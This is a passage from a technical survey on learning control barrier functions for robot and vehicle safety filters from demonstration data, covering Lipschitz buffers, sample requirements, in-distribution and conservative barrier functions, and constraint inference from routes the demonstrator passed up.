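and that $h$ satisfies the derivative condition throughout $D$. Here $\bar D$ is the union of the $\epsilon$-balls around those demonstrated states that training requires to be safe, which turn out not to be all of them. The safe-side condition puts $\bar D$ inside the learned safe set $C$, and the condition on the shell keeps $C$ inside $D$. The last inclusion, that $D$ lies inside the geometric safe set $S$, is an assumption.

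### The buffer

If every demonstrated state had to be safe by the full margin, the conditions would contradict each other for any choice of margins. A point on the edge of $D$ belongs to the shell, so $h$ must be negative there. But the point also lies exactly $\epsilon$ from some demonstrated state, so the safe-side condition requires $h$ to be zero or positive there.

Robey and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of slope. Some demonstrated state and some unsafe sample are at most $\epsilon + \bar\epsilon$ apart. Between them, $h$ must fall from $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$, which requires a slope of at least $(\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}})/(\epsilon+\bar\epsilon)$. This slope may exceed the limit for the shell.

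Their solution is to give $h$ more room to fall. The designer picks a Lipschitz constant $L_h$ below the limit, and a demonstrated state keeps its safe label only if its distance from every unsafe sample is at least

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h}.$$

This is the shortest distance over which a function with that constant can fall by the required amount. States closer than this form a buffer. Training still uses their recorded actions in the derivative term but no longer requires $h$ to be positive there, so the learned boundary may lie anywhere in the buffer.

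If a single $L_h$ must satisfy both limits, the buffer must be wider than $\bar\epsilon(1+\gamma_{\text{safe}}/\gamma_{\text{unsafe}})$ and at least as wide as $\epsilon(1+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/\gamma_{\text{safe}})$. The required width is smallest when the margins are in the same ratio as the distances, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}/\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} = \epsilon/\bar\epsilon$. Both expressions then equal $\epsilon+\bar\epsilon$, so no buffer can be narrower than that.

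The boundary depends on the ratio of the margins and on the spacing of the samples. Making both margins ten times larger doesn't move it, because $h$ and its slope also grow tenfold.

In the garage example, the recordings are spaced every half metre from 3 to 8 metres, $\epsilon$ is 0.3, and the shell near the wall runs from 2.5 to 2.7 metres. One unsafe sample at 2.6 metres covers this shell with $\bar\epsilon = 0.1$. The buffer must be wider than 0.4 metres, so the recording at 3 metres loses its safe label. The next one, at 3.5 metres, guarantees safety only from 3.2 metres outwards. The boundary can therefore lie anywhere between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. Failure occurs at 2 metres, so the filter blocks between 0.7 and 1.2 metres of usable floor.

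Now suppose the recordings are 10 centimetres apart, with $\epsilon = 0.06$ and a shell from 2.90 to 2.94 metres. One unsafe sample in the middle of the shell gives $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$, and the same calculation puts the boundary between 2.94 and 3.04 metres. The extra data make the boundary more predictable, but they move it towards the closest demonstrated state, at 3 metres, not towards the wall.

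Lindemann and colleagues, who use the same buffer, acknowledge that it allows a smoother function but shrinks the safe set. $L_h$ cannot be measured until the function has been trained, so the designer has to guess it, train, measure the result and try again with different settings. Lindemann and colleagues build this loop into their algorithm, and they concede that satisfying every constraint may be impossible in practice.

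### The planar experiment

Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a system with two coordinates, each following $\dot x_k = -x_k + (x_k^2+1)u_k$. The geometric safe set contains all points where neither coordinate exceeds 1.

The demonstrator was a controller that drove along three circles around the origin, with radii 0.2666, 0.3 and 0.3333, and Robey and colleagues took 80 points from each. They added short runs at many angles, inwards from radius 0.4666 to 0.3666 and outwards from 0.1333 to 0.2333. Only the points on the circles kept their safe labels. The short runs lie in the buffer, where they supply actions that bring the system back towards the circles. The unsafe samples lie on two circles, one outside the data at radius 0.5 and one inside it at radius 0.1.

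They represented $h$ as a weighted sum of 200 randomly chosen cosine waves, known as random Fourier features. With this choice and a linear $\alpha$, fitting $h$ is a convex problem once the designer leaves the Lipschitz limits to be checked afterwards, so the solver can find the best weights. The margins and distances give these limits:

| Condition | Margin | Distance to nearest sample | Slope limit |
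|---|---|---|---|
| $h \ge 0$ near safe samples | 0.1 | 0.01666 | about 6 |
| $h < 0$ on the shell | 0.3 | 0.0333 | about 9 |
| Derivative condition on $D$ | 0.01 | 0.01666 | about 0.6 (slope of $q_i$) |

Between the outermost safe circle and the unsafe circle at 0.5, $h$ has to fall by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1667, an average slope of at least 2.4. The required slope is the same on the inner side, between 0.2666 and 0.1. Both limits on $h$ easily allow this slope.

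The learned safe set is a ring from radius 0.2333 to 0.4 (both approximate), inside a demonstrated ring from about 0.1333 to 0.4666, and it keeps about 53 percent of the demonstrated area. The theorem guarantees in advance only the balls around the safe circles, which reach from about 0.25 to 0.35 and cover 30 percent of the demonstrated area.

Part of this loss came from choosing a buffer of 0.1667, which corresponds to $L_h = 2.4$. A slope of 6 would satisfy both limits on $h$ and require a buffer of only 0.067, so safe labels could have extended to a radius of about 0.43.

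The derivative condition leaves much less room. With $\alpha(r) = r$, $h$ is one of the terms in $q_i$, and it has a slope of 2.4 or more somewhere. Unless the other term cancels that slope, $q_i$ is too steep for a limit of 0.6. Robey and colleagues passed this test by checking the actual value of $q_i$ at each sample, which can be well above the margin of 0.01. For example, if $q_i$ has a slope of 2.4, a value of 0.04 at the sample is enough. The proof allows this because it uses only the value at the sample and the slope around it.

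Another shortcut in the check is less rigorous. For the Lipschitz constant around each sample, they used the length of the gradient at the sample itself, but the function may be steeper elsewhere in the ball. A rigorous version needs a limit on curvature:

$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_i) - \|\nabla h(x_i)\|\,\epsilon - \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,\epsilon^2 .$$

The balls are so small that the correction hardly matters for $h$. At a sample where $h$ is 0.1 and its slope is 4, the conclusion could fail only if $L_{\nabla h}$ exceeded 240, which seems unlikely for a smooth function whose values change by a few tenths across the ring. The gap in the argument is more serious for $q_i$, because the margin is smaller and the correction involves third derivatives of $h$.

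### Steepness and the number of samples

Covering a region of diameter $r$ in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $(r/\bar\epsilon)^d$ samples, and $\bar\epsilon$ has to be below $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L_h$. The requirement is therefore of order

$$\left(\frac{r\,L_h}{\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{d}.$$

In six dimensions, halving the Lipschitz constant cuts the number of samples by a factor of 64. Overestimating the constant by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples by a million.

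For a regular grid, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the exact step, $2\bar\epsilon/\sqrt d$. With this step, the theorem would need about 30 million samples for the simulated car of Lindemann and colleagues, which has a four-dimensional state and safe and unsafe margins of 0.05. This assumes that $h$ has a slope of at most 1, which makes the grid step 0.05, and that the grid covers speeds from 0 to 5.6 m/s, 17 units of the speed controller's internal term, 2 metres of sideways error and 1 radian of heading error. The derivative margin was only 0.01, which would require 625 times as many samples at the same slope.

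Rescaling the coordinates could reduce these numbers considerably, since $h$ probably changes little with the controller's internal term. But the two-aircraft test suggests that designers choose margins by testing what works. Robey and colleagues used a grid search, which gave margins of 3.0 on the safe side, 0.5 on the unsafe side and 0.05 for the derivative condition.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* also derives probabilistic guarantees, which can need fewer samples but allow a small part of the region to violate the condition.

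### Bounding the slope of a neural network

For random Fourier features, a formula bounds the slope. In the planar experiment, with 99 percent probability over the random choice of waves, the slope is at most about 2.2 times the length of the weight vector, so a weight vector shorter than about 2.7 would keep the slope below 6. The training objective includes minimizing the size of the weights, which lowers this bound.

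The Lipschitz constant is harder to compute for neural networks. Finding the exact value is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) surveys the available methods.

The simplest upper bound multiplies the norms of the network's weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector. This bound is usually far too high because it assumes that each layer's output points in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues report an estimate that, if these directions were independent, accounting for them would divide the bound by about $\pi$ for each layer after the first. The aircraft network had three weight matrices, so the simple bound would be about ten times too high. A factor of ten in each of six coordinates gives the factor of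 a million again. The real factor may differ because trained layers are not independent.

Measuring the gradient at many points gives a lower figure but no guarantee, since the steepest point may lie between them. Robey and colleagues pointed to a method that gives tighter upper bounds using semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization. Researchers later found counterexamples to the method's most general form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the method using only diagonal matrices, which avoids the counterexamples.

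The sampling conditions need a bound that holds inside each small ball, not for every possible input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such local bounds. Its algorithm goes through the network layer by layer, finds the range of inputs each neuron can receive when the network's input lies in the ball, and uses that range to narrow the neuron's possible slopes. The running time grows only linearly with depth. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the length of the gradient at the centre, and no valid bound can be lower than that. However, the designer has to repeat the calculation for every sample.

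In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method except sampling for bounding how fast a network's gradient changes, so nobody could use such a bound to rigorously check the derivative condition for a neural barrier function. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) and *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) now provide such methods. Both combine curvature bounds with the gradient at a point to estimate a network's nearby values more tightly. The planar check of $h$ lacks this correction.

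Correcting $q_i$ in the same way requires a bound on how fast the second derivatives of $h$ change. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) provides one for smooth, fully connected networks and describes it as the first that is practical to compute. These results could make every step of the planar check rigorous for a small neural network, although the bounds may be loose enough to require many more samples.

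Another approach is to fix the Lipschitz constant before training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at a target. The network's architecture prevents its slope from exceeding a chosen limit, whatever its weights, and its second derivatives can also be bounded. For a barrier function, this would end the cycle of guessing, training and measuring. The designer could calculate the buffer and sample spacing before training, and would then know which demonstrated states have to lose their safe labels.

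The barrier conditions can also be checked without a Lipschitz constant. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher dimensions). In each simplex, they bound $h$ and its gradient above and below by linear functions and check the barrier conditions on those bounds. If the result is inconclusive, they split the simplex along its longest edge and try again. Most of the splitting happens where $h$ or the derivative condition is close to zero, whereas a uniform net has to be equally fine everywhere.

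They fully verified all six test networks. The easiest took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 regions, compared with 635 seconds for an older type of solver. The hardest, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions on an old consumer graphics card. The aircraft network had layers of the same size, but its six inputs might still be too many for this method.

For edge labelling, such a program could check directly that $h$ is negative on the shell and that the derivative condition holds on $D$. The proof would then no longer depend on the margins, which would matter only for training.

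### Whether the demonstrated region is really safe

None of these tools can check whether $D$ lies inside $S$. The program by Vertovec and colleagues takes $S$ as an input, and the theorem assumes $D \subseteq S$. This assumption means that the demonstrator stayed at least $\epsilon$ away from the failure set in every recorded state.

Suppose the garage has a shelf that the designer doesn't know about, so failure begins at 2.8 metres from the wall instead of 2. The driver knew about the shelf and stopped at 3 metres. The recordings, shell, margins and slope limits are the same as before, and every check passes. But with $\epsilon = 0.3$ the demonstrated region extends to 2.7 metres, so the learned safe set may include the stretch between 2.7 and 2.8 metres, where the car hits the shelf.

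A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the claim weaker and so more likely to be true, but the gaps in the data limit how small it can be. If the recorded states form a grid with step $s$ in $d$ dimensions, the balls of radius $\epsilon$ around them cover the region only if $\epsilon$ is at least $s\sqrt d/2$. For a step of 0.5, this minimum is 0.25 in one dimension and 0.61 in six. A designer with sparser data therefore has to assume that the demonstrator kept a larger distance from danger.

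The best justification is physical knowledge of where failure begins. In the planar experiment, the demonstrated ring ended at a radius of 0.4666 and the nearest failure was at 1, so the demonstrator's clearance was about 30 times the required 0.01666. But Robey and colleagues knew $S$ exactly and had used it to write the barrier function that kept the demonstrator safe. The experiment confirms that the sampling argument works when the premise is true, but it doesn't show how often the premise would be true for a demonstrator whose limits are unknown.

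Partial knowledge of what causes failure can be enough to choose $\epsilon$. If a parking sensor recorded the distance to the nearest obstacle during every demonstration, the designer could set $\epsilon$ below the smallest reading or discard the closest recordings. Only the coordinates that define failure matter here. If failure means touching a wall, a state with the same position and a slightly higher speed is still in $S$, and the derivative condition must account for whether the car can stop in time. A distance sensor doesn't help with other kinds of failure, such as a load tipping over.

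Without a sensor, the designer can tell demonstrators how much distance to keep. If drivers are told to stay at least half a metre from everything, $\epsilon = 0.3$ leaves 20 centimetres for misjudgement. This makes the assumption explicit, but it works only if the drivers know where the dangers are and can judge the distance. It also reduces the usable space, because the demonstrated region then ends at least 20 centimetres short of the failure set, and the buffer removes more.

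The demonstrator's imprecision provides weaker evidence for $\epsilon$. A driver whose line varies by 20 centimetres from run to run, and who has never touched the wall in a thousand runs, was probably aiming to stay more than 20 centimetres away from it. This supports a value of $\epsilon$ only in places that the driver passed many times, but the clearance is likely to be smallest during rare manoeuvres near obstacles.

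These arguments hold only if distance in the state space has a physical meaning. When a robot works from camera images, the state may be a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from each image. Nobody can tell a demonstrator to stay 0.3 units from failure in such a space, and an image of a clear path may lie close to an image of a blocked one.

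## Simulating actions the demonstrator would not take

Castañeda and colleagues generate unsafe examples by starting from actions, which avoids having to choose a distance in the state space. A steering command means the same thing whether the state is a position in metres or a list of numbers extracted from an image, and the recordings show which commands the demonstrator gives in each situation. The method assumes that a command the demonstrator would hardly ever give leads to an unsafe state. They call the result an in-distribution barrier function because its filter is meant to keep the machine in states like those in the data.

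### From an unlikely action to an unsafe label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model to the recordings that gives, for each state $x$, a probability density $\pi(u \mid x)$ over the demonstrator's actions.
2. At each demonstrated state, draw several candidate actions at random.
3. Keep the candidates whose density is below a threshold $p$.
4. Simulate each of these for one time step and label the resulting state unsafe.

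The action model is a mixture of bell curves. Where some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single curve would peak between the two, wrongly making driving straight at the obstacle the most likely action.

Suppose the driver in the garage never exceeds 1 m/s. When the car is 3 metres from the wall, a candidate speed of 4 m/s towards it is very unlikely, and would bring the car to 2.6 metres from the wall in a tenth of a second. The method labels that distance unsafe, although failure begins only at 2 metres.

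The loss has the same three penalties as before, but it uses the generated states as the unsafe examples and replaces each sum with an average. The derivative penalty uses a model $\hat f(x)+\hat g(x)u$, which may be learned from data, in place of the true dynamics. This penalty covers every recorded state-action pair, so the filter should permit as many of the demonstrator's actions as possible.

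### Why nearby examples teach more

The first two penalties adapt noise-contrastive estimation. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed learning a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The best classifier depends only on the ratio of the data density, $p_{\text{data}}$, to the noise density, $p_{\text{noise}}$, so if the noise density is known, the data density can be recovered from the classifier.

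A barrier function needs less than this. Gutmann and Hirayama (2012), in *Bregman divergence as general framework to estimate unnormalized statistical models*, point out that estimating a density takes the whole ratio, while classification takes only the boundary where the two classes are equally likely. The hinge penalties locate such a boundary. At a given state, raising $h$ between $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ reduces the safe penalty in proportion to $\lambda_s\, p_{\text{data}}$ and increases the unsafe one in proportion to $\lambda_u\, p_{\text{noise}}$. If the network is flexible enough and the derivative term does not interfere, $h$ ends up positive where

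$$\lambda_s\, p_{\text{data}}(x) > \lambda_u\, p_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

and negative where the inequality is reversed.

Noise far from the data is too easy to classify. If the recordings start 3 metres from the wall, an unsafe example at 0 metres allows the boundary to be anywhere in those 3 metres, while one at 2.9 metres narrows the range to 10 centimetres. Once $h$ is below the margin at the distant example, the hinge penalty there is zero and the example contributes nothing more to training. The original form of *Noise-contrastive estimation* has the same problem. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* recommends noise that resembles the data for this reason, and Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, proved that badly chosen noise makes the loss so flat that training is difficult.

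This is why Castañeda and colleagues simulate only one time step. But the noise can also be too close to the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, showed that the best noise distribution generally differs from the data distribution. For instance, when estimating the variance of a Gaussian, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. Noise that is too close is more harmful when learning a barrier function, because demonstrated states are labeled unsafe wherever the noise coincides with them.

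### Working from camera images

A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, far too many to treat as a state. Castañeda and colleagues train an encoder network to compress each image, together with the previous compressed state and action, into a short list of numbers (three in their navigation test), which serves as the state $x$. A decoder network reconstructs the image from this list, which forces the encoder to keep the information needed for the reconstruction.

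A third network learns how the compressed state changes under each action. It has the form $\hat f(x) + \hat g(x)u$, which keeps the safety filter's problem quick to solve. For training, the recordings are cut into short segments. The network predicts several steps ahead from the start of each segment and is penalised for errors in both the predicted states and the images decoded from them. The barrier function can be trained at the same time. In use, encoding an image and solving for the corrected action together take less than 5 milliseconds.

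The action model was trained on the simulator's true state, and the same model seems to have been used to generate the unsafe examples, so this part of the system may not have worked from images. A robot with only a camera would have to estimate the action probabilities from images too.

### The two experiments

In the first test, a round robot with a 1-metre radius moved around a 10-by-10-metre room with a 4-by-4-metre obstacle in the middle, seen from above. The data were 5,000 two-second trajectories of random actions, from which the researchers had discarded any that hit the obstacle or took the robot's centre out of the room. The reference controller headed straight for a goal. Over 20 five-second runs with random starts and goals, the robot spent 46.72 percent of the time in collision or out of bounds without a filter and 0.28 percent with the learned one.

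The second test used a simulated car in a corridor with four right-angle turns and images from the driver's viewpoint. A person drove the car to collect 450 five-second segments, about 37 minutes of driving. The reference controller drove straight ahead at 3.5 m/s, so without the barrier function the car hit a wall at the first corner. Over 20 runs of 50 seconds, the barrier function reduced the time in collision from 81.00 to 1.56 percent.

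They compared the barrier function with two simpler filters. Each filter searched 200 random actions and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. The first accepted actions whose density under the action model was above a threshold, and the second accepted actions for which the predictions of several separately trained dynamics models agreed. If no action qualified, the filter let the proposed one through. The table also gives the total intervention, which is the sum over time of the squared change to the proposed action, with each control scaled to run from −1 to 1.

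| Filter | Navigation: time in collision (%) | Navigation: intervention | Driving: time in collision (%) | Driving: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72 | 0 | 81.00 | 0 |
| Learned barrier function | 0.28 | 109.2 | 1.56 | 278.1 |
| Action probability, loose | 35.60 | 85.6 | 21.94 | 713.8 |
| Action probability, medium | 13.86 | 146.4 | 14.44 | 726.7 |
| Action probability, strict | 2.48 | 189.1 | 8.78 | 750.8 |
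| Model disagreement, strict | 43.92 | 150.2 | 78.74 | 28.7 |
| Model disagreement, medium | 43.82 | 94.5 | 78.60 | 42.8 |
| Model disagreement, loose | 42.88 | 52.7 | 81.50 | 208.9 |

The strict action-probability filter came closest to the barrier function, but it intervened 1.7 times as much in navigation and 2.7 times as much in driving. It forces the machine to imitate the demonstrator at every moment, whereas the barrier function allows an unusual action that leaves the machine well inside the data. Filtering by model disagreement hardly helped. In driving, its strictest setting intervened least, probably because no action passed the test and the filter stopped filtering.

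These are large improvements for a method that uses only images, or almost only images, but both tests suit its assumption. In the navigation test, the random trajectories filled the free space, so the edge of the data roughly matched the edge of the unsafe region. The action model was also unusually informative because a robot that acts at random takes every permitted action in open space. Discarding trajectories removed mainly actions that led into the obstacle or out of the room, so unlikely actions were usually dangerous. A person driving to a destination also avoids many actions that are safe but pointless.

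Castañeda and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the filter keeps the system in any particular set, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at separate points. The sampling argument for the shell does not provide this guarantee either, because it needs unsafe samples that cover the whole shell at a known spacing, and simulated actions give samples only at the states the model predicts.

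### When one place gets both labels

Suppose the garage recordings include one car 5 metres from the wall and another at 4.7 metres. At 5 metres, the demonstrator is unlikely to drive towards the wall at 3 m/s, and simulating that candidate action for a tenth of a second puts the first car at 4.7 metres. The method labels 4.7 metres as unsafe because an unlikely action led there, but also as safe because another demonstration visited it. The state contains only the distance to the wall, so $h$ has to give both cars the same value.

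This happens throughout the garage if the recordings are dense. For example, the recordings might cover 3 to 8 metres evenly, with speeds up to 1 m/s in either direction. If candidate speeds are drawn evenly between −5 and 5 m/s and only those faster than 1 m/s are kept, each one moves the car 10 to 50 centimetres in one step. Each metre of floor between 3.5 and 7.5 metres then receives 20 percent of the safe examples and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. With equal weights, the two hinge penalties cancel there, so positive and negative values give the same loss.

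A small change in the weights can change which positions count as safe. With Tabbara and Sibai's settings for a two-dimensional navigation task, $\lambda_s = 1$ and $\lambda_u = 1.2$, $h$ is negative from about 3.37 to 7.63 metres. Only a 37-centimetre strip at each end of the recorded range counts as safe, and the strip nearer the wall is the more dangerous part of the garage. A larger $\lambda_s$ fixes this example, but it may not help where a thinly recorded area borders a densely recorded one, because simulated actions from the dense side can outnumber the few safe examples.

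*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* attributes the method's poor result in a later two-dimensional test to this overlap, and expects less overlap in high-dimensional spaces, where recorded states lie further apart. Tabbara and Sibai found that the method did better with images than with positions, which supports this expectation. However, the labels can still be wrong when data are sparse, because an unusual action then leads to a state nobody visited, and the method labels that state unsafe without any recording that could show otherwise.

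The overlap can also arise without simulating unlikely actions. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* treats every state the learning agent visits as unsafe. As the agent gets better at imitating the demonstrator, more of those states coincide with demonstrated ones.

Raising the threshold $p$ makes more actions count as unlikely and so produces more overlap, while lowering it leaves only extreme actions and so produces fewer labels. The value of $p$ is hard to interpret because it is a density, not a probability. If the driver's speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a threshold of 0.1 excludes speeds more than 1 m/s from the average, and a threshold of $10^{-8}$ excludes those more than 3 m/s from it. Recording the speeds in centimetres per second instead makes every density 100 times smaller, so with a threshold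 of 0.1 even the driver's most typical speed would count as unlikely.

With large thresholds such as 0.1, Tabbara and Sibai often had to choose new weights and margins to stop training from giving every state the same value. They also found that a filter trained on badly conflicting labels can be worse than no filter. In the extreme case, they labelled the result of every sampled action as unsafe. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, this raised the average normalised cost, a measure of time spent over the limit, from 1.49 without a filter to 6.92 with a medium-sized network and 6.63 with a large one.

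**Step length.** Doubling the time step in the garage moves the unsafe examples twice as far. They then reach 2 metres instead of 2.5, and the ambiguous middle shrinks because more examples leave the recorded area. But the boundary becomes less certain, since the nearest unsafe examples are further from the data. A shorter step requires a steeper function, since $h$ must fall from one margin to the other over a shorter distance.

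A single step also changes the state of a machine with momentum very little. A car moving at 3.5 m/s that turns at 1 radian per second for 0.05 seconds changes its heading by about 3 degrees and moves less than half a centimetre to the side. The car can easily recover from that state, and a less precise driver might reach it often.

The method simulates actions that the demonstrator avoided, so the dynamics model has little or no data on their effects. If the model underestimates how far an action moves the car, the states labeled unsafe overlap the demonstrated safe states. If it overestimates, there is a gap between the safe and unsafe examples. In a compressed image space, the predicted state may not correspond to any real image, because the training penalties on predictions cover only recorded actions.

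### Lowering the score instead of assigning a label

Tabbara and Sibai keep the simulated actions but drop the rule that their results are unsafe. For each recorded safe state, they draw actions uniformly, simulate each for one step to reach a state $x'_v$, and add a penalty proportional to

$$\tau \ln \sum_v \exp\!\big(h(x'_v)/\tau\big).$$

This is a soft maximum, a smooth version of the largest value in the sum. Reducing it puts the most weight on the states with the highest scores. With $\tau = 0.7$, their setting for navigation, and three simulated states scoring 1, 0.3 and −0.4, the first state gets about 67 percent of the weight, the second 24 percent and the third 9 percent.

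The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which learns from recorded data and lowers the estimated value of actions absent from that data. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (2019), an earlier related paper, sampled random states near the demonstrations and lowered their estimated value.

In the garage, this penalty pushes $h$ down at 4.7 metres, and the safe recording there pushes it back up. The two conflict less sharply because $h$ does not have to be negative. At an unvisited state, nothing counters the penalty.

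The penalty does not determine where $h$ should cross zero, though. For that, conservative barrier functions need training states already labelled safe or unsafe, with real examples of both. In the two-dimensional navigation test, Tabbara and Sibai labelled states inside the obstacle as unsafe and states at least 3 units from it as safe, and left out the rest. For the swimming robot, they based the labels on the known speed limit. The method therefore deals with unfamiliar states once some failures are known, but it does not supply the unsafe examples missing from safe demonstrations.

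The extra penalty made no clear difference in two-dimensional navigation, where filters trained with and without it both prevented every collision. With camera images, it cut the share of runs with a collision from 14.0 to 1.3 percent, averaged over three reference controllers, and raised the share that reached the goal from 60.0 to 79.3 percent. For the swimming robot, the average cost was 0.59 with the penalty and 2.34 without it.

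### Learning only from recorded actions

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, avoid simulating unfamiliar actions during training altogether. They start from a known function $\ell(x)$ that is negative on the failure set, such as the distance to the wall minus 2 metres in the garage. Ideally, the barrier function would satisfy

$$h(x_t) = \min\{\ell(x_t),\; \max_u h(x_{t+1})\},$$

so a state's score is the worst value of $\ell$ still to come if the machine acts as well as it can. A car that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop gets a negative score.

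A sufficiently low constant also satisfies this equation, so they blend in some of $\ell$ directly. They also replace the best possible action with the recorded one, which leads to the recorded next state $x'$. The training target becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(x) + \rho \min\{\ell(x),\, h(x')\},$$

with $\rho = 0.99$. On its own, this would score the demonstrator's average behaviour. To approximate the best recorded action, they use a squared error that counts underestimates more heavily than overestimates. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a state whose recorded actions lead equally often to targets of 1 and 0 gets a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Weights too close to 1 and 0 make training rely on lucky outcomes: with 0.99 and 0.01, the cost for a simulated hopping robot rose from 0 to 0.27.

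In a test with a car and a round obstacle, 98.28 percent of runs with the filter were safe, compared with 93.56 percent for conservative barrier functions and 92.87 percent for in-distribution ones. The filter still used learned dynamics to choose its corrections. When Tayal and colleagues also used the learned dynamics to train a barrier function, the share of safe runs fell to 94.64 percent, which supports the concern about simulating actions outside the data.

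The method needs no separate list of unsafe states, but it needs the value of $\ell$ at every recorded state, which requires knowing the failure set. It also needs recordings that include failures. If every demonstration is safe, $\ell$ is positive at every recorded state, and the targets settle at positive values because they are built from averages and minima of positive numbers. Nothing in the loss then makes $h$ negative anywhere. The car data included failures because they came from 1,500 runs of random steering that started anywhere in the area, including inside the obstacle.

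## Using routes the demonstrator passed up as unsafe examples

Safe recordings can contain indirect evidence of danger. If a driver in a hurry takes the long way round, something was probably wrong with the short way. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used this idea to generate unsafe examples. The method needs more information than the earlier ones: the start and goal of each demonstration, how the machine moves, and what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance or time.

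### Cheaper routes as counterexamples

Suppose a demonstration is the best safe route from its start to its goal, judged by the demonstrator's objective. Any better route that the machine could physically follow must contain at least one unsafe state, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find routes that score better than the demonstration on the demonstrator's objective. The algorithm treats a whole route as one point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstration, it picks a random direction in this space and works out how far it can change the route that way while keeping it physically possible and better-scoring than the demonstration. It then moves a random part of that distance and repeats. After enough steps, it samples the better-scoring routes evenly.

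They then divide the state space into cells and look for values $o_i$, equal to 1 if cell $i$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, that satisfy

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} o_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{cheaper route}} o_i \ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper route. Usually many maps of the cells fit. To find the cells that are certainly unsafe, the program marks each cell safe in turn and searches for a map that still fits. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe.

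In this example, a robot moves on a floor with three rows, A to C, and five columns. It moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, and each move costs 1. There is an obstacle in B3, the middle cell, but the designer doesn't know that. The 15 cells can be marked safe or unsafe in 32,768 ways, and three demonstrations narrow these down as follows.

| Demonstrated route | Moves | Cheaper route | Cells that could be to blame | Maps left |
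|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 to B5 through row A | 6 | Along row B, 4 moves | B2, B3, B4 | 224 |
| B1 to B4 through row A | 5 | Along row B, 3 moves | B2, B3 | 96 |
| A3 to C3 through column 4 | 4 | Straight down, 2 moves | B3 | 16 |

The second demonstration ends in B4, so B4 is safe. After the third, B3 is the only cell on the passed-up route that could be unsafe. The more efficient alternative to the first demonstration, along row B, had three cells that could be unsafe, so it ruled out only an eighth of the remaining maps, whereas a route with one such cell rules out half. For this reason, Chou and colleagues also sample routes that copy most of the demonstration and change only a short stretch.

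B2, C1, C2 and C5 are still undetermined. A trip from A2 to C2 would show whether B2 is safe, since the demonstrator would either drive straight through it or go around. Some cells can never be determined. If the obstacle were a three-by-three block, for example, every route through its centre would also cross an edge cell, and that cell alone would explain why the demonstrator avoided the route.

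Chou and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the machine moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, the method can identify unsafe states with certainty only within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set. This limit matters little for a barrier function, which only has to stop the machine at the edge, but gaps along the edge matter more. When the cost is path length, the method can't identify any unsafe states with certainty along long straight edges, because no shorter route has just one state there.

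One test of this idea used a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle. After four demonstrations, 256 maps were consistent with the safe cells alone, and adding the more efficient routes that the demonstrator passed up reduced these to three. No further demonstration could distinguish between the last three, because no trip has a more efficient route through only one of the two uncertain cells.

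A grid becomes impractical as the number of coordinates grows. If the designer knows the general shape of the unsafe set, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) search for the parameters of that shape instead, in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*. In the floor example above, if the obstacle is known to be a single rectangle, only two of the 16 maps remain, one with B3 alone and one with B2 and B3.

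Demonstrating the best possible safe route is also hard for a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) requires only that the demonstration be close to a local optimum, a route that small changes cannot improve. It treats a state as certainly unsafe only if the state is unsafe under every constraint that fits the demonstrations.

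### Why the whole route cannot be labelled unsafe

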